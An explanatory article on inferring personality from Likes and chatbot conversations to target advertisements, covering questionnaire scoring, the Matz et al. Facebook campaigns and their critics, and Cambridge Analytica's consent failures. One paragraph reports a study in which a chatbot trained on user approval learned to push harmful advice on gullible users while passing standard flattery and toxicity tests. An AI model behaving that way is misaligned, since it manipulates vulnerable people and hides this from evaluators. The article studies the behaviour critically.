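# Inferring personality traits from conversations and behaviour to target offers: privacy, consent and harm to users

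## Personality traits, inference and targeted offers: the basic concepts

Psychological targeting means estimating people's personality traits from records of what they do or write, and using the estimates to decide which offers they see or how an advertiser words them. The records can be behavioural data, such as likes, clicks, purchases and viewing time, or conversational data, which consists of what people type or say to a chatbot and its replies. The practice became a public issue after 2016, when the voter-targeting firm Cambridge Analytica claimed to build advertisements around traits such as openness and extraversion, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) recount in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. Chatbots have since provided richer data. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* that a question about holiday plans may be enough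 to infer a person's income, and that OpenAI has introduced personalized advertisements based on conversation context.

Nora, an invented user, asks a chatbot in one month how to get out of a colleague's birthday party and then for holiday ideas without group activities. On a travel site run by the same company, she clicks on single cabins and scrolls past the hostels. She has never told the company that she is an introvert, but in June the site shows her a forest cabin under the line "No small talk. Your own key, your own stove." Her brother, who organises a football team, sees the same cabin at the same price, advertised as "Room for eight friends".

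Four steps lead to that line. First, the company collects data on Nora's messages, her clicks and the hostels she ignored. From this data it infers a trait, meaning it estimates her score on a personality scale she never filled in. It then chooses or words an offer to suit people with that score, which produces a trait-matched message. Finally, it measures the response by counting clicks and bookings, and adjusts the next round.

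If Nora books the cabin, that doesn't prove the offer worked because it matched her personality, since the quiet line may be the better line for everybody. To find out whether the trait mattered, the company would have to show both lines to people at both ends of the scale and check that each line did better with its intended readers. Researchers ran comparisons of this kind on Facebook, using Likes to reach introverts and extraverts, and later work on automated advertising such as *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) builds on them. A business has less reason to run these comparisons, since it only needs sales to rise.

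### The Big Five and introversion

The trait in Nora's case comes from the Big Five, the standard model of personality, which describes people using five continuous traits: openness (curiosity, imagination, a taste for art), conscientiousness (order, persistence, reliability), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness, energy), agreeableness (compassion, respect, trust) and neuroticism (anxiety, sadness, mood swings). Introversion is the low end of the extraversion scale.

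A personality questionnaire turns answers into a score by simple arithmetic. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) presents one in which people rate 60 short statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Twelve of the statements concern extraversion. Six describe an extraverted person, such as "is talkative", and the other six describe the opposite, such as "tends to be quiet". The scorer reverses the answers to the second six by subtracting each from 6, then averages all twelve numbers to get the extraversion score. Some people agree with almost anything, and this balance means that their agreement with one half of the statements cancels out their agreement with the other half.

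Suppose Nora's answers to the six direct statements add up to 14, and her answers to the six reversed ones to 22. Flipping gives 36 − 22 = 14, so her score is (14 + 14) / 12 = 2.33. The 1,000 internet users in one of Soto and John's samples averaged 3.23, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 0.80. Nora therefore stands about 1.1 standard deviations below the average, and if scores follow a bell curve, some 13% of people score lower still. The twelve statements also divide into three narrower scales of four statements each:

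| Scale | Nora (invented) | Average in Soto and John's internet sample (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Sociability | 1.25 | 2.95 (1.05) |
| Assertiveness | 2.25 | 3.28 (0.93) |
| Energy level | 3.50 | 3.47 (0.89) |
| Extraversion as a whole | 2.33 | 3.23 (0.80) |

Nora has ordinary energy but little desire for company. Another person could also score 2.33 because they have little energy, and a line about small talk might not appeal to them.

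The questionnaire also has errors. When 110 students took it again after eight weeks, their two extraversion scores correlated at 0.84. When friends, partners and other acquaintances rated 184 students, their extraversion ratings correlated at 0.69 with the students' own scores, the highest agreement for any of the five traits. Shorter versions with 30 and 15 statements exist, but Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* page recommends the full one for most studies because it is more reliable. The shorter versions are therefore a less reliable check on inferred traits.

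Extraversion scores show no gap between "introverts" and "extraverts". Most people are in the middle, as the psychologist John Zelenski told National Geographic, and a type appears only when somebody picks a cutoff. With a cutoff at 3.25, people who score 3.2 and 3.3 would see different advertisements although they are nearly alike, while people who score 3.3 and 4.8 would see the same one. According to W. W. Norton's *Typological Approaches to Personality*, a textbook treatment, a person's type adds little or nothing to what the underlying trait scores already predict. Advertisers still use types because they have only two versions of an advertisement to show.

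### What "accuracy" can mean

One way researchers report the accuracy of trait inference is the correlation (r) between inferred scores and questionnaire scores. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024) cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) that found an r of 0.40 for extraversion inferred from social media traces. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in questionnaire scores that the estimates account for, here 16%.

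The alternative measure is the share of people a model puts in the right class. Panfilova and Turdakov list studies with figures from 65% to 94%, but these mean little without a comparison with guessing. If there are two classes of equal size, random guessing is right 50% of the time. If a company counts only the lowest-scoring fifth of people as introverts, a program that never labels anyone an introvert is right 80% of the time, even though it identifies no introverts.

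Correlation (r) and accuracy convert into each other when both sets of scores follow a bell curve and each is split at its middle. The share of people placed in the right class is then 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so an r of 0.40 gives 63%. One study on Panfilova and Turdakov's list reports 91% for extraversion, which would take an r of about 0.96. Even people's own answers correlate at only 0.84 with the answers they give eight weeks later. The study more likely used uneven classes, left out people near the middle, or tested its model on data too similar to its training data.

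Whether 63% accuracy is good enough differs for the advertiser and the person being classified. An advertiser with a million readers gains from sorting 630,000 of them correctly instead of 500,000, and a wrong guess wastes only one advertisement. A person picked at random has a 37% chance of being put in the wrong half, which matters more if the company uses the label for a more serious decision than choosing a slogan. Researchers have applied the same measures to chatbot logs.

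### Stated, stored and inferred

A company's information about Nora comes in three forms that people easily confuse. The first is her statement that she wanted to avoid a party. The second is a summary of that statement, such as "declined a colleague's birthday party", which the chatbot may store for use in later conversations. Chatbot makers call this memory. The third is the inference that she is introverted, a conclusion that appears in none of her messages.

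Monteiro and colleagues make the same distinction. In their example, a woman asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager for sick leave. A language model can plausibly guess her role at work, her relationship with the manager and the state of her health, although she has described none of them. They describe one step from the messages to explicit facts and a second from those facts to conclusions about the person. Errors arise particularly at the second step. In their study, the software inferred a lasting habit from one participant's single request. Deleting a stored fact also does not necessarily delete a conclusion that the system has already drawn from it.

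### Traits, topics and traits without a name

Most online advertising does not depend on inferring personality. If Nora asks about tents and sees an advertisement for one, the company has used contextual advertising, which relies only on the current page or conversation. If she sees the advertisement a week later because the company stored her interest in hiking, that is personalized advertising based on interests. Targeting by trait can apply to a wider range of products, including ones she has never looked at. An estimate that she is low in extraversion can shape the wording of an offer for a cabin, a bank account or a phone contract. This targeting is also harder to notice. Nora can guess why she keeps seeing tents, but she cannot compare her cabin advertisement with versions worded for other people.

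The boundary is less clear when an interest serves as a proxy, a permitted signal that stands in for something the person never stated. An advertiser that selects readers of articles on solo hiking may reach many introverts without mentioning personality. A system can even exploit a trait that nobody, including the system's makers, has named.

At the time of *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013), most recommender systems used matrix factorization. This method gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, with all lists the same length. It predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying their two lists pair by pair and adding up the products. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit past ratings or clicks, and no one decides what any number stands for. But if people low in extraversion tend to click on the same cabins, headphones and crossword apps, some combination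 of the numbers can come to correlate with extraversion, and the system will rank offers by it.

There is good evidence that something like this happens with other attributes. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018) showed experimentally that private information about users leaks from the numbers inside a standard recommender, and that hiding it involves a trade-off with recommendation quality. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) uses the established term "overlearning" for models that encode more than their training objective requires. Chatbots show a related effect. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five small language models pairs of conversations that differed only in hints at race, gender or age, then asked for five films. Depending on the model, the recommendations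 shifted significantly for four to seven of the nine groups tested, although no conversation named the group. The size of the shift correlated with a measurable signal inside the model (r = 0.87 in the strongest case). The study did not test personality, so extending the result to introversion is a modest extrapolation.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which bears more directly on personality, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to earn approval from simulated users. They wrote 2% of these users to be gullible or dependent and to reward bad advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that 2% and treated the others properly. It was not told to look for gullible people, and the result held even when the users' descriptions did not call them gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed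 no change from the original model. Real users may behave differently, but the mechanism needs only a reward and a cue that predicts it. A company whose system works this way can truthfully say that it keeps no personality scores.

### Four concerns

Inferring personality traits affects privacy because the company learns things the person did not disclose. Nora said she wanted to skip a party, and from that the company estimated her temperament. Withholding information gives only limited protection. *Recommending with an Agenda* describes a recommender that chooses which items to ask users to rate so that their ratings quickly reveal an attribute they chose to withhold. A wrong inference can also intrude on privacy, because the company then treats the person as someone she is not.

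Consent means agreement that is informed, specific and free. Nora's consent is informed if she knew that the company would estimate her personality, specific if she agreed to the use of that estimate in advertising and not just to "improving the service", and free if she could refuse and still use the chatbot. European law sets its own tests for these terms. People's reactions are consistent with the requirement that consent be specific. In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, 18 ChatGPT users rated their comfort with inferences about themselves at 3.75 out of 5 when the platform used them to improve conversations, and at 2.58 when advertisers used them.

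A person can agree to profiling without knowing what the profile contains. Transparency means being able to see an inference and contest it. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted to answer back: "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." Users can do this if the system stores its conclusion in writing, but if the trait exists only as a pattern in a few hundred numbers, there is no entry to display or correct. Yan and colleagues observe that users then cannot see the signal, dispute it or opt out.

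Manipulation is harder to define. Susser and colleagues reserve the word for intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons that the person can weigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* also counts guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging, which are often quite open. A working definition that covers both accounts is influence that works by exploiting a weakness or by escaping notice. By that definition, the cabin advertisement is a mild case at most. A preference for quiet is not a weakness, and the line gives Nora a true reason to book, although she doesn't notice why it was worded that way. "Everyone else has plans this weekend", aimed at people whom a model rates as lonely, would be a clear case. The requirement of intention is hard to apply to systems trained on clicks,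 where a harmful pattern can arise without anybody planning it. Dropping the requirement brings such systems within the definition but leaves open who is to blame.

### The case for personalization

Nora may like the cabin. She has to see some advertisements, and one that suits her wastes less of her time than one for a party hostel. *Recommending with an Agenda* acknowledges that detailed profiles let a service adapt to its users and also bring in money from targeted advertising. That money can pay for services that people use for free. People are also not always upset by inferences about them. Monteiro and colleagues' participants looked at conclusions that software had drawn from their own chat histories. They reported more interest than distress and rated 77% of the conclusions as accurate, and one compared the experience to reading a journal.

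Contextual advertising also pays for free services, so the benefit of trait inference is only what it adds to contextual advertising, in revenue for the company and relevance for the user. Clicks and sales measure the revenue but are a poor guide to relevance, because a click looks the same in the company's figures whether the offer served the person well or reached them at a weak moment.

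## Facebook Likes and advertisements matched to introverts and extraverts

Between 2007 and 2012, Facebook users could take personality tests in an app called myPersonality and see their results immediately. The app also asked for access to their profiles, including their Likes, which are clicks that express approval of a band, film, brand or slogan. The resulting database held Likes and questionnaire scores for millions of people. Researchers first used it to measure how much Likes reveal about personality, and later to target real advertisements at introverts and extraverts. They and their critics still disagree about how to interpret the sales figures.

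### From Likes to trait scores

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 volunteers from the United States. They first made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if the person had clicked that Like and 0 if not. About 10 million of the roughly 3.3 billion cells, or 0.3%, held a 1.

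Giving each column its own weight in a formula would have been risky. With almost as many columns as people, a formula can fit the questionnaire scores by coincidence and then fail on anybody new. The researchers therefore compressed the table with singular-value decomposition, a standard method that, like the matrix factorization in recommender systems, describes each person by a short list of numbers. It approximates the table A as a product of three smaller ones:

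A ≈ U S Vᵀ

Each row of U describes a person and each row of V describes a Like, both using 100 numbers, and S holds the strength of each of the 100 components. A component is a group of Likes that tend to occur together. If many people Like both "Stargate" and "Computers", both may have weight in the same component, and a person who clicked only "Stargate" then resembles a person who clicked only "Computers".

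The next step was linear regression on the questionnaire scores:

predicted score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

The C's are the person's 100 numbers, and the regression sets α and the β's to bring its predictions as close as possible to people's questionnaire scores. In an invented example with two components, α is 0 and the β's are −0.3 and 0.2. If Nora's numbers are 2 and 0.5, her predicted extraversion is (−0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 0.5) = −0.5, or half a standard deviation below average.

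Kosinski and colleagues checked the formula by cross-validation. They split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the formula on nine, predicted the scores in the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. The predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at r = 0.40 for extraversion, 0.43 for openness, and about 0.3 for the other three traits. They note that 0.43 is close to 0.50, the correlation between people's openness scores when they took the questionnaire twice. But 0.50 is a low correlation between two sittings, and the questionnaire had only 20 items for all five traits. For extraversion, the predictions' correlation with the questionnaire was about half the correlation between two sittings.

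The paper also contains higher figures for other attributes, such as 88% for telling gay men from heterosexual men. *Toward Psychoinformatics* misreads results of this kind as predictions that succeed in more than 80% of cases. The 88% means that the model correctly ranks a randomly chosen gay man and a randomly chosen heterosexual man 88% of the time. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, and its user sets the cutoff so that the error rate is the same for each, about 85 of every 100 men it flags as gay are heterosexual. Kosinski and colleagues warned that even incorrect predictions could endanger a person's freedom or life.

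They also found that users gain little protection by avoiding pages that obviously reveal a trait. Fewer than 5% of the users they labelled as gay had Liked openly gay pages, so the model relied on popular pages that were only moderately informative, such as "Britney Spears". Some Likes had no obvious link to the trait they predicted, such as "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Even one randomly chosen Like made predictions slightly more accurate than having none, and each further Like added less than the one before.

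Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, repeated the exercise with 86,220 volunteers and a 100-item questionnaire. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* describes their method as LASSO regression, which penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero, keeping the most informative predictors. Their predictions correlated with people's own answers at 0.56, while ratings by Facebook friends reached 0.49. Part of the rise from the 2013 figures may come from the longer and more reliable questionnaire. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the model needed 10 Likes to do better than a coworker and 70 to do better than a friend. Quartz's *Facebook data know you better than your own mother* reported that with 227 Likes, the average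 in the study, it did better than everyone except spouses. "Better" here means closer to how people describe themselves on a questionnaire, so a spouse who disagrees with that description, perhaps rightly, counts as less accurate.

Pooled results from many studies are lower than 0.56. The meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which Panfilova and Turdakov cite, found average correlations of 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for openness, 0.35 for conscientiousness, 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.29 for agreeableness. A second meta-analysis, by Marengo and Montag (2020), found a correlation of 0.39 for extraversion and an average of about 0.3 across all traits. Accuracy rose when researchers combined several kinds of traces and added demographic information. These rough estimates are enough for an advertiser who only needs a large audience that leans towards introversion.

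### Reaching introverts without scoring anyone

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) describe three advertising campaigns they ran, which reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook let advertisers select users by interests, which it derived from Likes, but not by personality, so the researchers used those interests as proxies for personality traits.

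For the first campaign, the researchers calculated the average extraversion of the people who had clicked each of 65,536 Likes. They kept Likes with at least 400 users whose averages on the other four traits were close to normal, so that an "extravert" Like would not also be, say, an "agreeable" one. From those available in Facebook's advertising menu, they chose the eight with the highest extraversion and the eight with the lowest. The extraverted Likes included "Making People Laugh" and the band "Slightly Stoopid", and the introverted ones included "Stargate" and "Computers". The researchers entered these as interests, and Facebook showed the advertisements to women aged 18 to 40 in the United Kingdom who were associated with at least one of them.

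The two audiences differed less than their names suggest. On average, users with the extravert Likes scored 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, and users with the introvert Likes scored only 0.20 below it. If scores within each group spread as widely as in the whole population, about 42% of the "introverts" were more extraverted than average. The averages also came from users in the United States, while the advertisements went to British women. Matz and colleagues tested the method separately and consider it valid, but they acknowledge that the meaning of a Like can change. Liking "Game of Thrones" may have signalled introversion in 2011, when the series was new, and much less once it became widely popular.

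This method requires no individual personality scores. Facebook gave the researchers only totals for each group, so they could not identify the women who saw the advertisements or ask for their consent. The University of Cambridge's psychology department gave the study ethical approval. Matz and colleagues argue that working with groups preserved people's privacy, but they also describe how a company could use the method to target individuals. The company advertises a link only to people who have Liked something associated with introversion, so anyone who follows the link unknowingly reveals a probable trait. If the visitor then places an order, the company can attach the trait to a name.

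The people who filled in the questionnaires had chosen to take a test, but their answers made it possible to target women who had never taken one. Those women could not have prevented this by refusing to use the app. Kosinski and colleagues had warned in 2013 that Likes could be used to predict the traits of large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge.

### Clicks, purchases and installs

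The first campaign advertised a beauty retailer. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts, and 38 women who judged them agreed on which were which. Two of the taglines, quoted in The Psychologist, were "Dance like no one's watching, but they totally are" for extraverts and "Beauty doesn't have to shout" for introverts. Each audience saw both kinds, so the researchers could compare matched with mismatched wording.

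The second campaign, for a crossword app in the United States, used openness instead of extraversion. It had one advertisement for curious and imaginative people and another for traditional and down-to-earth people. The third campaign promoted a bubble-shooting game. Its maker already targeted women aged 35 and over who played similar games, and the Likes for those games indicated that this audience was 0.25 standard deviations below average in extraversion. The researchers compared the company's usual text, "Ready? FIRE! Grab the latest puzzle shooter now! Intense action and brain-bending puzzles!", with one for introverts: "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

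| Product | Advertisement written for | Audience | People reached | Clicks | Purchases or installs | Purchases or installs per 100,000 reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Introverts | Introverts | 762,197 | 2,637 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Beauty retailer | Extraverts | Introverts | 762,218 | 2,710 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer | Extraverts | Extraverts | 814,308 | 2,573 | 117 | 14.4 |
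| Beauty retailer | Introverts | Extraverts | 791,270 | 2,426 | 90 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app | High openness | High openness | 29,277 | 427 | 140 | 478 |
| Crossword app | Low openness | High openness | 27,763 | 295 | 149 | 537 |
| Crossword app | Low openness | Low openness | 18,210 | 296 | 174 | 956 |
| Crossword app | High openness | Low openness | 8,926 | 112 | 37 | 415 |
| Bubble game | Introverts | Players of similar games | 209,480 | 1,537 | 784 | 374 |
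| Bubble game | Everyone (usual text) | Players of similar games | 324,770 | 1,830 | 1,053 | 324 |

Matz and colleagues summarise their results as up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. The click figure comes from the crossword app and the purchase figure from the beauty retailer, so no single campaign achieved both.

The 50% is less impressive as a number of sales. For the beauty retailer, matched advertisements reached 1,576,505 women and led to 238 purchases, while mismatched ones reached 1,553,488 and led to 152:

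- matched: 238 / 1,576,505 × 100,000 = 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women
- mismatched: 152 / 1,553,488 × 100,000 = 9.8 purchases per 100,000 women

Matched advertisements produced 1.54 times as many purchases per woman reached as mismatched ones, a difference of 5.3 purchases for every 100,000 women. Allowing for sampling error, the difference could be from about 3 to 8. More than 99,980 of every 100,000 women who saw a matched advertisement bought nothing. The retailer still had reason to care about the difference, because it paid per campaign rather than per sale. It spent about £1,900 on each set of advertisements, or roughly £8 per purchase for the matched ones and £12.70 for the mismatched ones.

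Matched and mismatched advertisements had about the same click rate, 331 per 100,000. Byron Sharp, a professor of marketing science, raised this objection in a statement from the University of South Australia (2018). The click rate was highest when introverts saw the extravert advertisement, and click rates overall were slightly below the industry average. Sharp is right about the clicks, but that combination also sold the least. The whole difference in sales arose after the click, when 4.6% of the women who clicked on a matched advertisement made a purchase, against 3.0% for mismatched ones. Matched wording may have attracted more serious customers, or Facebook may have shown the matched advertisements to such customers in the first place.

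In the crossword campaign, people low in openness installed the app more than twice as often after seeing the advertisement written for them. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after seeing the advertisement written for the other group, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The bubble game gained about 50 installs per 100,000 from the text written for introverts, but that campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison. The text may have worked because tired people of any temperament prefer a puzzle to wind down with. Matz and colleagues refer to additional analyses against this explanation, but the campaign's design cannot rule it out.

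Sharp and colleagues also argued that only two of five comparisons favoured matching. One way to reach that count from the table is to look at purchases and installs within each audience. Matching has a clear advantage among introverts and among people low in openness. Matched advertisements also did better among extraverts, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Matching has no advantage among people high in openness, and the game doesn't test matching. Matz and colleagues instead pooled the two audiences in each campaign, and the pooled differences are statistically significant. Pooling is a legitimate way to test whether matching works on average, but it hides how heavily the result depends on one audience in each campaign.

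All three products were harmless because the researchers wanted to start with something ethically uncontroversial. They recorded what people clicked and bought, but did not ask whether buyers were pleased with their purchases or later regretted them. The campaigns therefore provide no evidence of harm to users. Matz and colleagues warned that someone could use the method to show casino advertisements to people with traits linked to problem gambling. They also mentioned reports that it was used in the 2016 US election, but were uncertain whether those reports were true.

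### Who saw which advertisement

In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised the more fundamental objection that the Facebook campaigns did not randomly assign users to advertisements. Random assignment is meant to ensure that the groups differ only in the message they see. Facebook's advertising system instead holds an auction each time a user is about to see an advertisement, and the winner depends on the advertiser's bid and on how likely the system predicts the user is to click or buy. Two advertisements with the same target audience can therefore reach different people within it.

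An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the wording of an advertisement has no effect on anybody, and a few keen shoppers buy at a rate of 500 per 100,000 while everyone else buys at a rate of 5. If keen shoppers make up 2.2% of the introverts who see the introvert advertisement, but 0.6% of the introverts who see the extravert one, the purchase rates would be about 15.9 and 8.0 per 100,000, almost exactly the rates in the table.

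The crossed design rules out some simpler explanations. If the introvert advertisement were better overall, it would sell more to both audiences, and if introverts were keener on cosmetics, they would buy more whichever advertisement they saw. To produce the observed pattern, the delivery system would have to find better customers for the matched advertisement in both audiences. That is a more specific coincidence than a general imbalance, but a system that predicts each user's response to each advertisement could do this.

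Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, in *Reply to Eckles et al*, agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but thought the algorithms were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The original paper also reported that the effects held after controlling for age in the beauty campaign, and for age and gender in the crossword campaign.

In the beauty campaign, the two advertisements reached almost identical numbers of introverts, which suggests that the groups were comparable, although groups of equal size can still differ. But in the crossword campaign, one advertisement reached 18,210 people low in openness and the other only 8,926, and the clearest result for that app comes from comparing these two groups. That campaign ran on Facebook, Instagram and a network of other apps and sites, so the two advertisements may also have appeared in different places to different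 kinds of people.

The gap of 238 to 152 purchases is too large for ordinary sampling error, so it is probably not a fluke. The matched campaigns sold more as delivered, but it remains unknown how much of the gain came from the fit between wording and personality and how much from the selection of viewers. This hardly matters to the retailer, which gets the sales either way, but it is very important for the claim that knowing people's personality makes them easier to persuade.

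### Divergent delivery in later experiments

Marketing researchers now call this problem divergent delivery. *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (Braun and Schwartz, 2025) illustrates it with a landscaping company that tests an advertisement about sustainability against one about beauty. The platform may show the sustainability version to people who like outdoor activities and the beauty version to people who like home decor. If the sustainability version wins, the company cannot tell whether its message was better or its viewers were more receptive. Braun and Schwartz argue that platforms have little incentive to separate these effects, because they earn money from placing advertisements well, not from running clean experiments.

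For years researchers had documented the problem in only a handful of tests. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured it in 181,890 A/B tests, in which advertisers on Meta, Facebook's parent company, compared two or more campaigns. They checked whether the people who saw each version differed in 86 characteristics. Fourteen were ordinary, such as age, gender, language and number of friends. The other 72 were numbers that Meta's advertising system uses to represent each user. In 22% of the comparisons, the two groups differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. By comparison, the introvert and extravert audiences in the beauty campaign differed by 0.74 standard deviations in extraversion.

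Some of this imbalance came from advertisers rather than the algorithm, because many had deliberately given their versions different budgets or audiences. Burtch and colleagues therefore looked at 46,912 tests in which these settings were identical. When advertisers asked Meta to find likely buyers, 14.4% of the differences still exceeded the threshold. When they asked only for their advertisement to become widely known, 5.07% did. Searching for buyers gives the system more grounds for treating each advertisement differently, and the beauty campaign counted buyers.

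Meta also offers Lift tests, which compare people who can be shown a campaign with people who cannot. The auction runs as usual for both groups, but Meta removes the advertisement just before it would appear to the second group. Both groups therefore pass through the same selection, and in 3,204 such tests only 0.16% of the differences exceeded the threshold. A Lift test measures how many purchases an advertisement adds. The 2017 study had no group without advertisements, so some of its buyers might have bought anyway.

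Four of the five researchers on Burtch's team work for Meta, one of them part-time. The fifth, Brett Gordon, co-wrote the 2018 objection. They stress that divergent delivery is intentional and useful to advertisers, who want to know how a campaign will perform under normal conditions. Braun and Schwartz agree that A/B tests suit this purpose, but the two groups disagree about whether the tests can isolate the effect of the wording. Burtch and colleagues found no meaningful imbalance in three tests with very strict settings, and little in 17 more. All of these tests used identical budgets and audiences, a single still image, the goal of reaching many people, and about one showing per person. Twenty tests out of so many are limited evidence, and Burtch and colleagues say that no configuration guarantees balance.

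The results from Burtch and colleagues also weaken one defence of the 2017 study, which is that Matz and colleagues controlled for age and gender. Advertisers outside Meta can check only the age and gender of the people they reached, and Burtch and colleagues warn that audiences balanced on those two may still differ in other ways. The controls therefore cannot show whether the audiences were equally interested in cosmetics or crosswords.

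Researchers have begun to change their methods to address the non-random distribution of advertisements. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field study of how comments under advertisements affect readers, used equal budgets, launched all versions at once, aimed for one showing per person and asked the platform to optimise for reach instead of engagement. *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, a guide by 31 researchers, mentions assigning whole geographical areas to different messages as a workaround. The problem persists, however, and *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* reports signs that Meta's system did not distribute the study's advertisements at random.

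Most later evidence on the wording of advertisements comes from other kinds of studies. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that personalized messages written by ChatGPT influenced people more than general ones, in studies totalling 1,788 participants. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* describes earlier findings on political microtargeting as mixed, with some studies showing effects that were weak or appeared only under particular conditions.

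## Cambridge Analytica and consent to personality profiling

Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling company founded in December 2013, assigned personality scores to about 30 million named American voters. Matz and colleagues, by contrast, aimed their advertisements at groups and did not score named individuals. Cambridge Analytica belonged to the British SCL group, worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign among others, and filed for bankruptcy in May 2018. Public debate about the company often mixes up three questions. There is strong evidence on whether people consented, partial evidence on whether the scores were accurate, and very little evidence on whether the targeting changed votes.

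Much of the detail comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In November 2019, FTC commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips set out the findings against Cambridge Analytica in *Opinion of the Commission*. The company never answered the charges, so the FTC's rules allowed the agency to treat them as established without a hearing.

### The quiz and its promise

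In late 2013 or early 2014, the company learned that researchers at the University of Cambridge could predict personality from Facebook Likes, and it looked for someone to do this commercially. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university, was an attractive partner because he already had a Facebook app. In April 2014, Facebook announced that new apps could collect data only from their own users, but it let existing apps keep collecting data about their users' friends for another year.

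Kogan founded the company Global Science Research (GSR), which signed a contract in June 2014 with SCL Elections, which was acting for Cambridge Analytica. GSR agreed to collect Facebook profiles in 11 states, compute personality scores and match them to voter records. Kogan converted his old app into one called thisisyourdigitallife. According to Phillips, Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid all the costs, more than $500,000. They also rewrote the app's terms of use and added survey questions, including some on national security, which interested one of their clients.

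The survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans in four waves and paid them a few dollars each. During the survey, the app asked for permission to download their Facebook data, and at first, half refused. Cambridge Analytica and Kogan then added a promise to the request that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app did download each person's Facebook User ID, a permanent number that leads to their profile.

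### How the app reached the friends

If Nora's brother had taken the quiz, the app would also have copied Nora's name, gender, date of birth, city and Likes without anyone asking her. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), filed against Facebook on the FTC's behalf, alleges that Facebook released friends' data on the app user's permission alone. Friends could prevent this only by changing a setting on a page about apps, which was separate from the page called Privacy Settings. Facebook could still pass posts restricted to "Friends" to the developers of any app a friend used. It had put a warning about this on the Privacy Settings page, but removed it about four months after a 2012 FTC privacy order took effect. Facebook settled these allegations without a trial.

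The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, also investigated. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that Kogan had asked Facebook in May 2014 for permission to keep collecting data for research after the one-year grace period ended. Facebook refused because the request broke its terms of service, but let the app run for the rest of the grace period.

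Published totals differ because they count different groups:

| Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| App users worldwide | about 300,000 | ICO |
| App users in the United States | 250,000–270,000 | Phillips |
| Friends whose data the app collected | 50–65 million | Phillips |
| Everyone affected worldwide | up to 87 million | Facebook's estimate, in the ICO letter |
| US voters whose data reached SCL | about 30 million | ICO |
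| App users in the United Kingdom | 1,040 or 1,765 | Two Facebook figures, in the ICO letter |
| Everyone affected in the United Kingdom | at least 1 million | Facebook's estimate, in the ICO letter |

By the FTC's figures, the app collected data on between 185 and 260 friends for every person who gave permission, so more than 99% of the people in the data had not agreed to its collection. Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, told the British Parliament in 2018 that the company had used other Facebook quizzes, and that the total number of people affected was probably well above 87 million.

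### From Likes to voter records

Kogan used the quiz-takers' answers and Likes to build a formula that predicted traits from Likes alone, as Kosinski and colleagues had done. He then applied it to the quiz-takers' friends, who hadn't answered any questions. He generally trusted a score only if the person had at least 10 Likes.

To link the scores to voters a campaign could find, GSR and SCL looked for each person in SCL's voter files by name, date of birth and location. According to the ICO, this produced records containing a voter's ID, name, address and age, together with predicted personality traits, probable party and how often they voted. SCL then used the matched data to compute further scores, including for partisanship, and to group similar voters for possible advertising. In 2015, GSR extended the work to the other 39 states, with fewer personality measures, and handed over the data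 it had used to train the formula.

### What people had agreed to

The FTC found the app's promise deceptive. Phillips inferred from the early refusals that the promise had probably changed a substantial number of people's decisions. The FTC's other two findings against the company concerned Privacy Shield, a scheme for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. The company still claimed to take part and follow the rules after letting its membership lapse. All three findings concern false statements, so the one about the app protects only the quiz-takers, to whom the company made the promise, and not their friends.

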